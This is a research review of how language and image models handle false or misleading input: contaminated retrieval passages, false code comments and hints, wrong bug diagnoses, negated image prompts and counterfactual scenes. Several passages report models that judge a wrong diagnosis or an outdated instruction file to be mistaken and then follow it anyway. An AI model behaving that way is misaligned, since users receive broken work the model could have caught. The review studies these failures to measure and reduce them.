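Search results usually mix good and bad material. In *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models a question with twenty passages and increased the share of inappropriate ones in steps of 5%. The inappropriate passages were fake news, non-factual statements, hate speech and private data, so only some of them count as false text here. GPT-4o scored each response for consistency with a reference answer and for "cleanliness", the absence of inappropriate material. Response quality is the average of the two scores.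 The table shows response quality at some of these shares for Qwen2, a small open model, before and after the fine-tuning described below.

| Inappropriate passages | Qwen2 | Qwen2 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.1 | 77.6 |
| 5% | 61.9 | 76.4 |
| 10% | 59.2 | 75.1 |
| 25% | 59.3 | 75.8 |
| 50% | 55.2 | 75.5 |
| 75% | 54.3 | 76.1 |
| 95% | 47.8 | 76.2 |

Nearly half of the total decline occurs with just one bad passage in twenty. GPT-4o's response quality fell by 23% when a single piece of fake news appeared among accurate passages. Wang and colleagues explain this with the Rescorla-Wagner model, a theory of how animals learn to associate stimuli. In their adaptation, each additional passage of a given type adds influence in proportion to how far that type is from its maximum influence, so the first bad passage has the largest effect. Part of the drop may have a simpler explanation,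 since a response is no longer clean once it repeats any bad material, and one bad passage is enough for that to happen.

This curve does not include a prompt without passages, but a separate test of four small models, with a fixed share of fake news, does. With the mixed passages, all four models were more consistent with the reference answer than with no passages (62.7 against 46.1 for Qwen2-1.5B), but they scored lower on cleanliness (51.2 against 83.3 for the same model). The average of the two scores was lower with the mixed passages for three of the four models. Whether contaminated context is worse than none therefore depends on whether the user cares more about getting the answer or about keeping fake news out of it. The automatic judge, GPT-4o, may also be too harsh on cleanliness, since it gave Gemma-2-2B 55.3 with mixed passages while human raters gave it 70.0.

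Wang and colleagues also trained models to label each passage as appropriate or inappropriate. The models got better at spotting bad passages, but their answers were little or no better than after ordinary fine-tuning. Training them to write out the labels and the answer together worked much better and produced the nearly flat column in the table. At least in these small models, recognising a bad passage and keeping it out of the answer seem to be separate skills.

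### Reasoning towards a wrong answer

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it produced a false answer without any steps that lead to it. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 school maths problems, each with a student's wrong answer. They asked it to write the reasoning of a confident seventh-grader who makes one plausible mistake and arrives at that answer.

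In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, her husband gives her 5 more, and she uses 3 and has 12 left. The package held 10 spoons, but the student answered 4. Claude set up x − 3 + 5 = 12 and found x = 10. It then wrote that since Julia had used 3 of her original spoons, the package size was 10 − 6 = 4. Nothing in the problem justifies subtracting 6. Ikram and colleagues call this pattern "correct-then-fudge".

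The paper doesn't report a separate rate for this problem. A second model rated 26,584 such pieces of reasoning for realism and gave 23.8% the lowest score, but that score also covers incoherent arithmetic and other reasoning that no seventh-grader would produce. Another 67.3% got the top score, so Claude found a plausible mistake most of the time.

The spoon example looks like deference because the model's own equation contradicts its final answer, but the prompt limits what one can infer from it. The prompt included the correct answer and an instruction not to refer to it, so reaching 10 doesn't prove that Claude solved the problem unaided. The prompt also banned words such as "wait" and "actually", which left Claude no natural way to point out the conflict. And because the request for a wrong answer was legitimate, a fudged step is a poor imitation of a student rather than a factual error.

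A second test in the same paper reverses the task. The model receives a student's flawed working with the final answer removed, along with an instruction to continue without correcting any mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the student's wrong answer in 21.6% of cases and the correct answer in 70.4%. For gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller open model, the figures were 50.6% and 20.3%. This prompt did not contain the correct answer, so Opus worked it out and repaired the error despite the instruction. A small Llama model fine-tuned for the study to continue flawed working reached the student's answer in 70.2% of cases and the correct one in 4.6%.

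The results for Opus suggest that false text influences a model less when the model can easily solve the problem itself. The fine-tuned model's results suggest that training can make a model rely more on such text, although a small model is also less able to find the right answer on its own.

### False comments in code

False comments make a cleaner test because they don't affect what a program does. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models to predict the output of short Python programs. They removed the existing comments, then inserted several kinds of misleading material that left the correct output unchanged. They used 800 synthetic programs from the CRUXEval benchmark and 479 questions about human-written programs from LiveCodeBench. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the models answered directly.

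| What was inserted | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant code | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| False comments about what lines do | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| The same sort of false message in print statements | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| A plausible but false hint about the result | 7.1 | 17.8 |

On average, false text was worse than none. The loss from irrelevant code shows roughly how much of this was due to distraction. On LiveCodeBench, false text lowered scores about four times as much as irrelevant code did, so its content must have mattered. On CRUXEval, a false hint lowered scores slightly less than irrelevant code did, so distraction could account for all of that loss. An irrelevant comment of the same length would have been a better control than extra code.

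Lam and colleagues also told the models to ignore comments. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o scored 64.5% on clean code and 45.7% with false comments, and the instruction raised the second score only to 45.9%. It seems more likely that a model answering at once relies on whatever text is available because it hasn't traced the program than that it is deferring to the comments, since the instruction should then have helped. Consistent with this explanation, step-by-step reasoning cut the average relative loss caused by false hints from 19.7% to 6.2%, and that caused by false comments from 24.1% to 14.9%. With reasoning, the instruction also began to help some models, raising DeepSeek-V3's score from 70.2% to 82.1%, compared with 92.1% on clean code.

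Among models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B lost at most 2.3 points to false hints but used roughly twice as many tokens or more. At its high reasoning setting, OpenAI's o3-mini answered every LiveCodeBench question correctly on clean code but lost 28.4 points when given false hints. It lost 19.6 points at the low setting, so more reasoning made it more vulnerable.

QwQ-32B broke down on 4 of the 479 LiveCodeBench questions, producing more than 32,000 tokens of reasoning on each. In the case that Lam and colleagues analyse, it computed the correct output early, rechecked its work repeatedly because its answer conflicted with the hint, and ended by writing "Hmm" thousands of times without settling on either the correct answer or the false one.

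False comments slightly raised average scores when the task was to find an input that produces a given output. Several inputs can be correct in this task, and Lam and colleagues think the comments led models towards shortcuts that happened to work. False hints still lowered scores by 20% in relative terms. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

### Wrong diagnoses and inherited mistakes

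There is less evidence on how false text affects the code that models write than on how it affects their predictions of what a program does. The most direct study, *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues, 2026), tested how well five models repaired 538 faulty Python programs when given a correct diagnosis written by a person, a confident diagnosis that blamed the wrong part of the code, or no diagnosis. All five models had their highest pass rates with correct diagnoses. The three open models (Qwen3-Coder, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5) had lower pass rates with wrong diagnoses than with none, the same order as in Xiao's study. GPT-5.3 Codex resisted wrong diagnoses best.

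In a separate prompt, Jaiswal and colleagues asked each model whether the wrong diagnosis identified the real cause of the bug. The models overwhelmingly answered no, yet they made more errors when given the same diagnosis as an instruction. The researchers conclude that the models detect that the instruction is wrong and follow it anyway.

This is better evidence of deference than any accuracy score, but the conclusion is slightly too strong. The models judged only wrong diagnoses, so a model that rejected every diagnosis would have appeared to recognize every error. Asking whether a diagnosis is correct may also prompt a check that the model doesn't carry out when told to fix the program. The result shows that the models could have caught the error, but it doesn't establish that they noticed it while fixing the program.

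Jaiswal and colleagues took programs that a wrong diagnosis had made worse and gave the models a new wrong diagnosis, along with a failing test, in each of up to five rounds. The models were no more likely to depart from the wrong advice in later rounds than in the first. When the models then had five rounds to repair the damaged code without outside advice, most programs never passed more tests than the original faulty version. The researchers describe this damage as irrecoverable, but they had selected programs on which the model had already failed, and a developer could restore the earlier version.

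None of this evidence fully measures how often coding models follow a false requirement, point it out, or correct it without saying so. Xu and Wu still provide the best figures on pointing it out. In their runs, Claude Code almost always mentioned the conflict with an outdated instruction file but mostly followed the file anyway. This also looks more like deference to the file than belief in it. There is even less evidence on false docstrings (the descriptions that programmers attach to functions) and false tests. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) studies the related problem of task descriptions that are ambiguous, incomplete or self-contradictory. As the descriptions became less clear, more of the generated programs ran normally but gave wrong results, which a user would miss by checking only that the code runs.

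Sometimes the code itself is misleading. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests on the same project, each starting from whatever the previous request had left. The agents got no warning when earlier work was wrong. They failed about twice as often when they started from a broken project as from a sound one, and only 14–33% of the tests that failed were ever repaired. This is only indirect evidence about false text, because broken code is a real part of the project, not a false description of it.

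The agents were also poor at spotting such mistakes. When asked whether a finished implementation was correct, they gave the right answer only 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The models in Jaiswal and colleagues' study did far better with wrong diagnoses, perhaps because a specific claim about one part of the code is easier to check than a whole implementation.

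## Image prompts that mention things not meant to appear

In over-realisation, an image model draws something that the prompt mentions but doesn't call for. This can happen even when the prompt is correct, whereas false comments and wrong diagnoses mislead a model because their content is false. If a user types "no horse" and gets a horse, she has described her picture correctly and the model has failed to follow her instruction. Such errors are still relevant to incorrect specifications because they show how strongly a word affects the output when the rest of the sentence gives no reason to draw what it names.

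The Bayes calculation for false descriptions suggests a possible cause of this effect. Captions mostly mention things that are in the picture, so the word "horse" accompanies pictures of horses far more often than pictures without them. A model that has learned only this association will draw a horse for "no horse". To leave the horse out, it must also have learned how "no" changes the meaning of the next word, from the few captions that mention absent things. This explanation is plausible, but the benchmarks below measure the error without tracing it to the training data.

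### Four ways to mention something without requesting it

Huang and colleagues built OverReal, a set of 698 prompts, to measure over-realisation in four situations:

- **Negation:** a bathroom with sinks and mirrors and "no horse anywhere in the scene".
- **Mental states:** Maya stands on a ridge and believes that there is a fierce tiger there.
- **Figures of speech:** "His vest is as green as a cucumber."
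- **Hidden things:** a man holds a whiteboard against his chest, with "Good luck!" on the side facing him.

The horse should not appear at all. The others may appear in certain forms, such as a tiger in a thought bubble, but a picture that leaves them out is also correct. Over-realisation is disruptive if the scene no longer makes sense, as when one generator put a cucumber on the man's head. It is silent if the scene still makes sense, as when a generator given "The coach is as fierce as a tiger" drew a tiger on the team's emblem and banner.

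The test covered three proprietary generators (GPT-Image-1.5, Ideogram v3 and Google's Nano Banana) and five whose parameters anyone can download. Claude Opus 5 labelled the images by answering a series of yes/no questions. Its labels for whether an image was over-realised agreed with human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, compared with 0.75 between two human annotators. Kappa corrects for chance agreement.

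Each generator over-realised between 41% and 73% of its images. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the generators, in per cent. The last column gives the pooled rate for all eight generators on prompts from real users.

| Situation | Prompts | Proprietary | Open | Disruptive (all eight) | Silent (all eight) | Real user prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 200 | 2–12 | 34–64 | 2–64 | 0 | 60 |
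| Mental states | 75 | 53–61 | 73–89 | 29–67 | 19–28 | 51 |
| Figures of speech | 237 | 32–51 | 39–62 | 7–28 | 25–40 | 28 |
| Hidden things | 186 | 69–95 | 75–89 | 54–78 | 11–22 | 80 |

The proprietary generators did much better than the open ones on negation but no better on hidden things. In all eight generators, most errors with figures of speech were silent, presumably because a scene usually has room for an extra object, such as a tiger on a banner. When an open model produced a disruptive image, its second image for the same prompt was correct only 12% of the time.

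Three of the four prompt sets contain only prompts on which a generator had already failed. Annotators wrote the prompts about mental states, figures of speech and hidden things, and had Gemini draw three images for each. They kept a prompt only if at least one image over-realised the mentioned thing and a second review confirmed it. The negation prompts came from templates and were not filtered this way. The range of 41% to 73% was therefore measured on difficult prompts, and the filter may have especially disadvantaged Google's own model, Nano Banana. It had the highest rate of the eight models on hidden things (95%), but only the sixth highest on real user prompts of that kind.

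The real prompts came from two public collections, and the researchers chose 397 of them by wording alone. One of the researchers relabelled 202 of the resulting images without seeing the automatic labels. Correcting for the differences between the two sets of labels lowers the rates in the last column to 51%, 42%, 26% and 68%, so the failure is common even in prompts that were not selected for difficulty. Such situations are rare, occurring in about 2% of a random sample of 10,000 user prompts. That may be an undercount, since the search relied on cue words and a prompt such as "a person reading a letter" can involve a hidden surface without containing one.

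Some of the labels are debatable. If a prompt quotes what a letter says, the user may well want to be able to read the letter in the image. Turning the page towards the camera is then a reasonable compromise, but Huang and colleagues count it as disruptive. In 266 of the 2,841 images that people labelled, one annotator saw over-realisation and the other saw a correct picture. The negation results depend much less on such judgements, because the only question is whether the object is there.

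### More likely than with no mention, but not more than with a request

When Huang and colleagues blanked out the mentioned word, they found the thing it names in at most 9% of images for any generator and situation. The table compares the rates with and without the word for the negation prompts.

| Generator | Object appears when negated | Object appears when left blank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 2% | 2% |
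| Ideogram v3 | 8% | 2% |
| Nano Banana | 12% | 3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 34% | 0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 43% | 2% |
| OmniGen2 | 51% | 1% |
| Qwen-Image | 64% | 1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 64% | 1% |

The difference between the columns is uptake. For two of the open models it is 63 percentage points, so a prompt that says "no horse" will usually produce an image with a horse.

Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, seem at first to contradict this. Their benchmark, T2I-NSI, contains 759,869 pairs of prompts written by a language model. One prompt in a pair might put a tiger in a jungle clearing, while the other describes the tiger as absent from it. The generator draws both, starting from the same random noise where its interface allows this. Three recognition models then score, from 0 to 1,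 how confidently they find the negated thing in each image. The median of the three is the presence R, and the sensitivity of the generator to the negation is

NSI = R(positive prompt) − R(negated prompt).

A generator that always draws the tiger on request and always omits it under negation would score 1. One that ignores the negation would score 0, and one that always does the opposite would score −1. A score near 0 can also mean that the generator never draws the tiger, so Gautam and colleagues also sort the pairs by the two presence values.

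Three open models, tested on about 152,000 pairs each, scored 0.038 (FLUX.2), 0.031 (Qwen-Image-2512) and 0.020 (Stable Diffusion 3.5). Two proprietary models scored higher: GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 on 1,200 pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 0.090 on 717. The open models averaged 0.027 on the same prompts as GPT-Image-1.5, so easier prompts don't explain the gap. A third proprietary model, Midjourney v7, did no better than the open models, but its score comes from only 228 pairs.

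Inversion, in which a model leaves something out when asked for it but includes it when told not to, occurred in 5 of about 456,000 cases for the open models and in none for the proprietary ones. Such a low count was almost inevitable because the definition requires a presence of at most 0.3 in the image for the positive prompt, and only about 0.6% of pairs had one. By a looser count, 4.2% to 8.3% of pairs had a sensitivity below −0.10, though some of that must be ordinary variation between images. Better evidence comes from a study in which nine people judged 600 pairs of images and found inversion in three pairs.

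The two benchmarks' results are consistent, but they compare negation with different baselines. Gautam and colleagues compare "no tiger" with a request for a tiger and find that negation slightly lowers the tiger's presence. Huang and colleagues compare "no horse" with a prompt that leaves the word out and find that negation makes a horse appear far more often in the open models' images. An object is thus most likely to appear when the user requests it, somewhat less likely when she rules it out, and far less likely when she doesn't mention it. GPT-Image-1.5 is an exception on the OverReal prompts, where ruling an object out worked as well as not mentioning it.

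### Two verdicts on the same proprietary models

A second conflict, between results on OverReal and T2I-NSI, is harder to resolve. GPT-Image-1.5 failed on only 2% of OverReal's negation prompts and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (also called Nano Banana) on only 12%, but both scored about 0.09 out of 1 on T2I-NSI.

Part of the explanation is that OverReal and T2I-NSI negate different things. OverReal's templates typically rule out an object that has little to do with the scene, such as a horse in a bathroom or a sandwich beside a terrier on a couch, so the generator can omit it and still draw a whole scene. T2I-NSI often negates the main subject, as in "No solitary Acacia tree". By design, only a fifth of its pairs concern a single object. The rest negate attributes, relations or more complicated combinations, such as "an uncovered fish tank", where the generator has to draw the tank but leave off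 its cover.

The real user prompts in OverReal support this explanation. They mostly negate a part or property of the subject ("no nose", "faceless", "without laces"), and the three proprietary generators failed on them 28% to 55% of the time. The low failure rates on the templates therefore show only that these systems can leave out an unrelated object, which is the easiest kind of negation.

The scoring also differs. OverReal's labels record only whether the object is anywhere in the image, and for negation they matched the human labels perfectly on the test images. T2I-NSI measures the difference in median confidence across three recognition models. One of them, CLIP, mostly gives values between 0.58 and 0.63 whatever the image shows. Nearly all of the measured difference comes from a second model, which answers questions about images, and taking the median discards much of it. For example,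 if a tiger disappears from the image and the three values go from 0.95, 0.70 and 0.60 to 0.05, 0.60 and 0.60, the median falls from 0.70 to 0.60, so a complete success scores 0.10.

The open models' low scores still mostly reflect real failures. In the human study, which covered FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, people still saw the negated thing in 87% of the images for negated prompts. But they counted 6.2% of a representative set of pairs as clear successes, compared with 0.5% under the automatic score, so the score understates how often negation works. Gautam and colleagues did not have people check the proprietary models, and a score of 0.09 can't be converted into a failure rate for them. On both benchmarks, the two proprietary models handle negation better than the open ones.

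In all three open models, sensitivity was highest when the prompt used an antonym or similar expression, such as "dirty" in place of "clean", and lowest when it used "no" or "not". For Qwen-Image-2512, the scores were 0.051 and 0.011. The unwanted word itself may be the problem, since "a dirty window" doesn't contain "clean", but the recognition models may also be better at some kinds of contrast than others.

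### Negated colours, materials and positions

A generator can satisfy "a non-wooden bench" by leaving out the bench. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by requiring every named object to appear. Its 4,800 prompts contain up to two positive and two negated statements about colour, material, direction, distance, relative size or depth. Prompts of the same kind with the same number of statements name the same number of objects, so a lower score on the negated version can't be due to extra objects. Object detectors and other recognition programs check each statement separately.

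Nine of eleven open model configurations did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one, by 22.7 percentage points on average. FLUX.2-klein-9B had the largest drop, from 72.8% to 29.0%. The exceptions were two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model that satisfied only about 36% of single positive statements. A model that often fails to draw a red cup when asked for one will also often satisfy "no red cup" by accident. For the same reason, Janus-Pro-7B's almost unchanged score (55.2% positive, 54.8% negated) doesn't show that it understood the negation.

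The effect is clearest for colour, where prompts such as "a red cup" succeed 85.0% of the time and prompts such as "a non-red cup" succeed 31.3% of the time. A generator that ignored the prompt and picked evenly from the benchmark's ten colours would avoid red 90% of the time, which suggests that the word "red" makes a red cup more likely even after "non-". This isn't proof, because real cups don't come in ten equally common colours and the benchmark has no control prompt that leaves the colour out, a gap Elfatairy and colleagues point out.

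Pass rates for distance were similar for positive statements (45.8%) and negated ones (43.2%). Every pair of objects counts as either near or far, so chance alone would give about 50% if all the objects appeared. The models probably had little control over distance in either case. Negated depth statements passed slightly more often than positive ones (44.0% against 41.7%), but more than half of the negated passes occurred because the evaluator couldn't tell which object was in front. The benchmark counts such a picture as passing "not in front of" and failing "in front of".

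Across the benchmark, 41.5% of failed statements failed because the image showed a property the prompt had ruled out. Half of all statements were negated, and about 49% of those failed this way. About 36% of positive statements failed even though their objects were present in the right number. Prompts that combined statements were harder, and when a prompt had two positive and two negated statements, no model got more than 8.4% of its images entirely right.

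### Metrics that reward the mentioned object

Developers often compare generators with automatic scores, but several common ones rate the wrong picture higher. CLIPScore turns the image and the prompt into vectors and measures how closely they align. The vector for a prompt containing "no horse" still resembles that of a picture with a horse, so adding the horse tends to raise the score. Preference scores such as PickScore and HPSv2 predict which image a person would prefer, not whether it satisfies the prompt.

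Huang and colleagues tested this on pairs of images from the same prompt and generator, one over-realised and one correct. CLIPScore, PickScore and HPSv2 each gave the over-realised image the higher score in 64% to 66% of pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The rate was 69% to 72% for disruptive images, the worse form of the error, and 44% to 50%, about chance, for silent images, the milder form.

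VQAScore, which is based on a model's answer to whether the image matches the prompt, was higher for the correct image in 95% of the negation pairs. But it was higher for the over-realised image in 67% of the pairs about mental states and 75% of those with figures of speech. Claude Opus 5 rated the correct image a better fit for its prompt in 88% of pairs. This figure probably overstates its accuracy, because it also supplied the labels that defined which image was correct.

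Elfatairy and colleagues found a similar weakness by a different method. They compared six similarity and preference scores with human judgements, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.49 on prompts with one positive statement and from −0.22 to 0.21 on prompts with one negated statement. Each set had only 90 images, so the individual values are imprecise, but the correlation fell by more than 0.25 for five of the six scores.

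Even a model that answers questions about images can mishandle negation. Elfatairy and colleagues tested eight models as judges, and all eight agreed less well with people when asked whether a bench was "non-wooden" than when asked whether it was wooden. It is therefore safer to ask directly about the thing that should not appear and count "no" as success.

### Rewriting the prompt

Huang and colleagues appended a sentence such as "No tiger should appear in the image" to prompts about mental states and figures of speech. With GPT-Image-1.5, the mentioned thing appeared in 14% of the mental-state images, down from 89%, and in 8% of the figurative ones, down from 57%. With the five open models, the mental-state rate hardly moved (86% to 85%) and the figurative rate rose from 54% to 66%. Part of that rise may come from the choice of prompts, because the comparison images covered fewer of them.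 Still, the extra sentence, which names the unwanted thing a second time, did not noticeably help these models.

Many services have a language model expand the user's prompt before the generator receives it. To isolate the effect of this step, Huang and colleagues gave the five open models prompts rewritten by two such programs, Qwen's and Ideogram's. For negation, mental states and figures of speech, the rewritten prompts lowered the over-realisation rate in 29 of the 30 combinations of prompt type, rewriter and model. Ideogram's rewriter eliminated 58% of the over-realised images and Qwen's 21%. In the one exception, Qwen's rewriter raised the negation failure rate of Qwen's own generator from 64% to 81%.

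The difference lies mostly in what each rewriter does with the unwanted word:

| What the rewritten prompt does | Images that over-realise the thing |
|---|---|
| Leaves the thing out | 2% |
| States that it is absent | 38% |
| Mentions it without calling for it to be shown | 60% |
| Describes it as visible | 84% |

These groups contain different prompts, and words may be easiest to delete from prompts that the generator would have rendered correctly anyway. The negation prompts allow a fairer comparison because both programs rewrote the same prompts, almost always in different ways. Ideogram's rewriter deleted the object in 95% of cases, while Qwen's stated its absence in 98%. Over-realisation was 0% after deletion and 35% after a statement of absence.

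Deleting the unwanted object from the prompt may also explain some of the proprietary generators' success on negation. They rewrite prompts internally, and users can't see the rewritten prompts from GPT-Image-1.5 and Nano Banana. So their image models might have the same weakness as the open ones but never receive the word "horse".

Even with Ideogram's rewriter, over-realisation was still about 48% for mental states and 79% for hidden things. Both rewriters usually kept the hidden thing in the prompt, and in about half of cases they described it as visible, for example through a gap in the lid of a closed box. Qwen's rewriter increased over-realisation for all five generators.

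Deletion also depends on the model being unlikely to draw the unwanted object by default. Huang and colleagues left out of their analysis eight negation prompts in which the unwanted object was a normal part of the scene, such as a keyboard beside a laptop. If a rewriter removes "no keyboard" from a prompt about a laptop, nothing in the prompt stops the generator from drawing a keyboard.

### Attention to the mentioned object

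The open generators process a prompt in two stages. A text encoder turns each word into a vector that also reflects the words around it. A second network, the backbone, uses those vectors to turn random noise into a picture. The encoder might lose the meaning of "no", or the backbone might fail to use it.

For each prompt that mentions something not meant to appear, Huang and colleagues wrote a control that does request it, such as "The coach is standing next to a tiger". They trained a simple classifier to tell the original from the control using only the encoder's vector for the word "tiger". Across four encoders, the classifier was right 81% to 100% of the time for negation, mental states and figures of speech, but only 53% to 62% of the time for hidden things, where guessing gives 50%.

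Qwen-Image's encoder is a language model that can also answer questions. When asked whether the negated object would be visible in the image, it correctly answered no for every original negation prompt, but the generator still drew the object in 64% of the images. Similarly, the language models discussed earlier rejected a wrong diagnosis when asked about it and then followed it when repairing code. So in three of the four situations, the necessary information reaches the backbone, but the backbone often doesn't use it. For hidden things, the information may already be missing from the encoder's output.

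The backbone draws on the words through attention. At each step, every patch of the unfinished image takes in information from the word vectors, weighting some more than others. In three backbones, a word for something merely mentioned received 83% to 90% of the attention it received in the control. For hidden things, the figure was 97% to 99%. Cue words such as "no", "imagines", "like" and "hidden" received only 60% to 76% as much attention as ordinary words. Images with more attention on the mentioned word were more likely to over-realise it. In FLUX.1-dev, the over-realisation rate rose from 44% in the lowest band of attention to 77% in the highest.

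The attention may cause the error, but the correlation could also arise in other ways. A patch that is turning into a cucumber may draw on the word "cucumber" because of what it already contains, and in the picture of the man in the green vest the attention was concentrated where the cucumber appeared. Objects that are easy to draw might also attract attention and appear often without one causing the other. High attention also does not mean that the backbone has mistaken a mention for a request. The classifier showed that the vector for "horse" in "no horse" carries the negation, so even a backbone that obeyed the negation might need to attend to it.

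One result in the same paper counts against the simplest version of the explanation, in which less attention to an unwanted object is enough to keep it out of the image. Qwen's rewriter puts the negation in its own clause, such as "No toilet is visible in the frame". In these clauses, Qwen-Image gave the unwanted object 0.58 times the attention of an average word, compared with 0.82 times in the original prompts. Yet the failure rate for this combination of rewriter and image model rose from 64% to 81%.

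To settle whether attention to a word causes the object to appear, an experiment could raise or lower the attention to that word alone while keeping the prompt and starting noise fixed. If the horse disappeared when the backbone attended less to "horse", the attention would be a cause. Huang and colleagues recorded attention but did not change it.

Elfatairy and colleagues changed the other stage, replacing the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with one trained to handle negation. Accuracy over the whole benchmark rose from 14.5% to 14.9%. The two versions also used different guidance strengths, which confounds the comparison, but the result fits the evidence that a better representation of "no" helps little if the backbone doesn't use it.

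## Image prompts that contradict what models have learned about the world

An image generator given the prompt "A butterfly is in a bee's hive" often draws a butterfly on a flower. This is the reverse of over-realisation, because the model leaves out the hive that the user requested. Such counterfactual prompts are legitimate requests, so the picture with the flower is a failure. But they conflict with the model's prior, much as a false "tall" does for a flat plate, so they help to show when the prior overrides the specification. According to the trust formula, this happens when a named feature is rarer than errors in the training captions. However, many of these combinations are so rare that the model has to generalise from other examples.

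*DCR*, by Kang and Zwicker (2026), shows that video generators can leave out the unusual part of a prompt. Given "a rainbow at night in the sky", the generator Mochi produced a daytime rainbow, and given "a snowy beach with waves", it produced a beach without snow. Kang and Zwicker had a language model replace the unusual part of each prompt with its most common counterpart, such as "a tropical beach" for "a snowy beach". The videos from the ordinary prompts closely matched those from the originals, so the unusual word made little difference. *RADIANCE* (2026) calls this prior dominance and notes that it can happen even when the model can draw both parts separately, such as a dolphin and thorns.

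### Worlds with different laws

In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested whether generators can draw a world in which a familiar law of nature or society no longer holds. Their benchmark, CF-World, has 1,092 scenarios from middle-school physics, chemistry, biology, geography and sociology. Gemini-3-Pro drafted them, and five of the researchers reviewed 3,000 drafts and kept 36.4%. Each scenario has three prompts, as in this example:

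- **Factual:** a person wades in a swimming pool.
- **Explicit counterfactual:** the water has infinitely strong surface tension, and the person walks on top of it.
- **Implicit counterfactual:** the water has infinitely strong surface tension, and the model has to work out what happens to the person.

Two vision-language models, which answer questions about images, scored every picture from 0 to 1. The score is a weighted average over questions about image quality (total weight 1–3), the feature being tested (12–16), and whether the rest of the scene fits the law (7–9). With weights of 2, 14 and 8, a flawless picture of ordinary wading would get 2/24, or about 0.08, on a counterfactual prompt. If an image generator scores below 0.5 on the factual prompt, both of its counterfactual scores for that scenario become zero.

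The table gives averages for the ten open and four proprietary generators, along with some individual results. Each cell shows the score from Qwen3-VL-235B, followed by the score from Gemini-3-Pro.

| Generator | Factual | Explicit counterfactual | Implicit counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open models (average) | 0.80 / 0.74 | 0.35 / 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.19 |
| BAGEL | 0.80 / 0.73 | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.16 / 0.15 |
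| BAGEL-CoT | 0.88 / 0.82 | 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.30 / 0.26 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.35 / 0.38 | 0.24 / 0.23 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.42 / 0.48 | 0.26 / 0.29 |
| Four proprietary models (average) | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.65 / 0.72 | 0.54 / 0.59 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.50 / 0.56 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.67 / 0.76 | 0.59 / 0.67 |

Every generator did worse on explicit counterfactual prompts than on factual ones, and worse still on implicit ones. Part of the drop from factual to explicit counterfactual prompts comes from the scoring. Lei and colleagues instructed the Qwen judge to be lenient on factual pictures, but to look for flaws in counterfactual ones and score them harshly. They added the harsher wording because Qwen had sometimes given high scores to pictures that looked ordinary. Gemini's instructions for counterfactual pictures were milder,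 and the proprietary models' average drop was only 0.18 under Gemini, compared with 0.28 under Qwen. For the open models, the drop was above 0.4 under both judges, so strict scoring can't explain most of their drop.

Lei and colleagues summarise these changes with a Prior Resistance Rate (PRR) and a Reasoning Retention Rate (RRR):

PRR = S₂ / √S₁ and RRR = S₃ / √S₂,

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's mean factual, explicit and implicit scores. Under the Qwen judge, PRR was 0.33–0.47 for the open models and 0.66–0.69 for the proprietary ones, while RRR was 0.30–0.45 and 0.61–0.71. Despite their names, these numbers aren't rates. A model that scored 0.25 on both factual and explicit prompts would have a PRR of 0.5, better than any open model under that judge, although it could draw hardly anything. The researchers treat both numbers as secondary, and PRR ranks the open models almost exactly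 as the explicit score does.

They also suggest that stronger knowledge of the ordinary world may make it harder for a model to draw counterfactual scenes. Their example is Qwen-Image, which beats FLUX.2-dev on factual prompts but not on counterfactual ones. That explanation seems doubtful, because FLUX.2-dev is better on both under the Gemini judge. Across the ten open models, the factual and explicit scores also have a correlation of about 0.74 under the Qwen judge, although the rule that sets some scores to zero contributes to that.

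BAGEL-CoT, a version of BAGEL that reasons before drawing, scored much higher than BAGEL on both kinds of counterfactual prompt. It improved even on explicit prompts, which already state the outcome and so leave little to deduce. Writing out the scene may help in the same way as a good prompt rewriter, and prompt rewriting could also explain some of the proprietary models' lead.

### What changing the names shows

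If a familiar name leads a model to produce a familiar image, describing the thing without naming it should help. Lei and colleagues tested this by replacing the names of the key objects or attributes in the explicit prompts with descriptive phrases, while keeping the altered law the same. For example, a prompt might say "a tall animal with a very long neck" instead of "giraffe".

All ten open models improved. FLUX.2-dev gained the most, from 0.42 to 0.51, while five models gained only 0.01 or 0.02, at most about twice the variation between random seeds. The average gain was 0.037, about 8% of the gap between factual and explicit scores. Lei and colleagues conclude that names activate learned pictures, but this isn't the main reason for the failures.

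Even the modest version of that conclusion needs a control that the paper doesn't report. A descriptive phrase also gives the model more detail about what to draw, so it might raise scores on factual prompts as well. The result is therefore consistent with an effect of learned priors but doesn't establish one. The paper also says that the gains reveal shallow, word-level associations in diffusion models and deeper ones in "unified" models, which handle text and images in one network. Its results don't support this distinction, because the unified models Show-o2 and Lumina-DiMOO gained more than the diffusion models SANA 1.5 and Qwen-Image.

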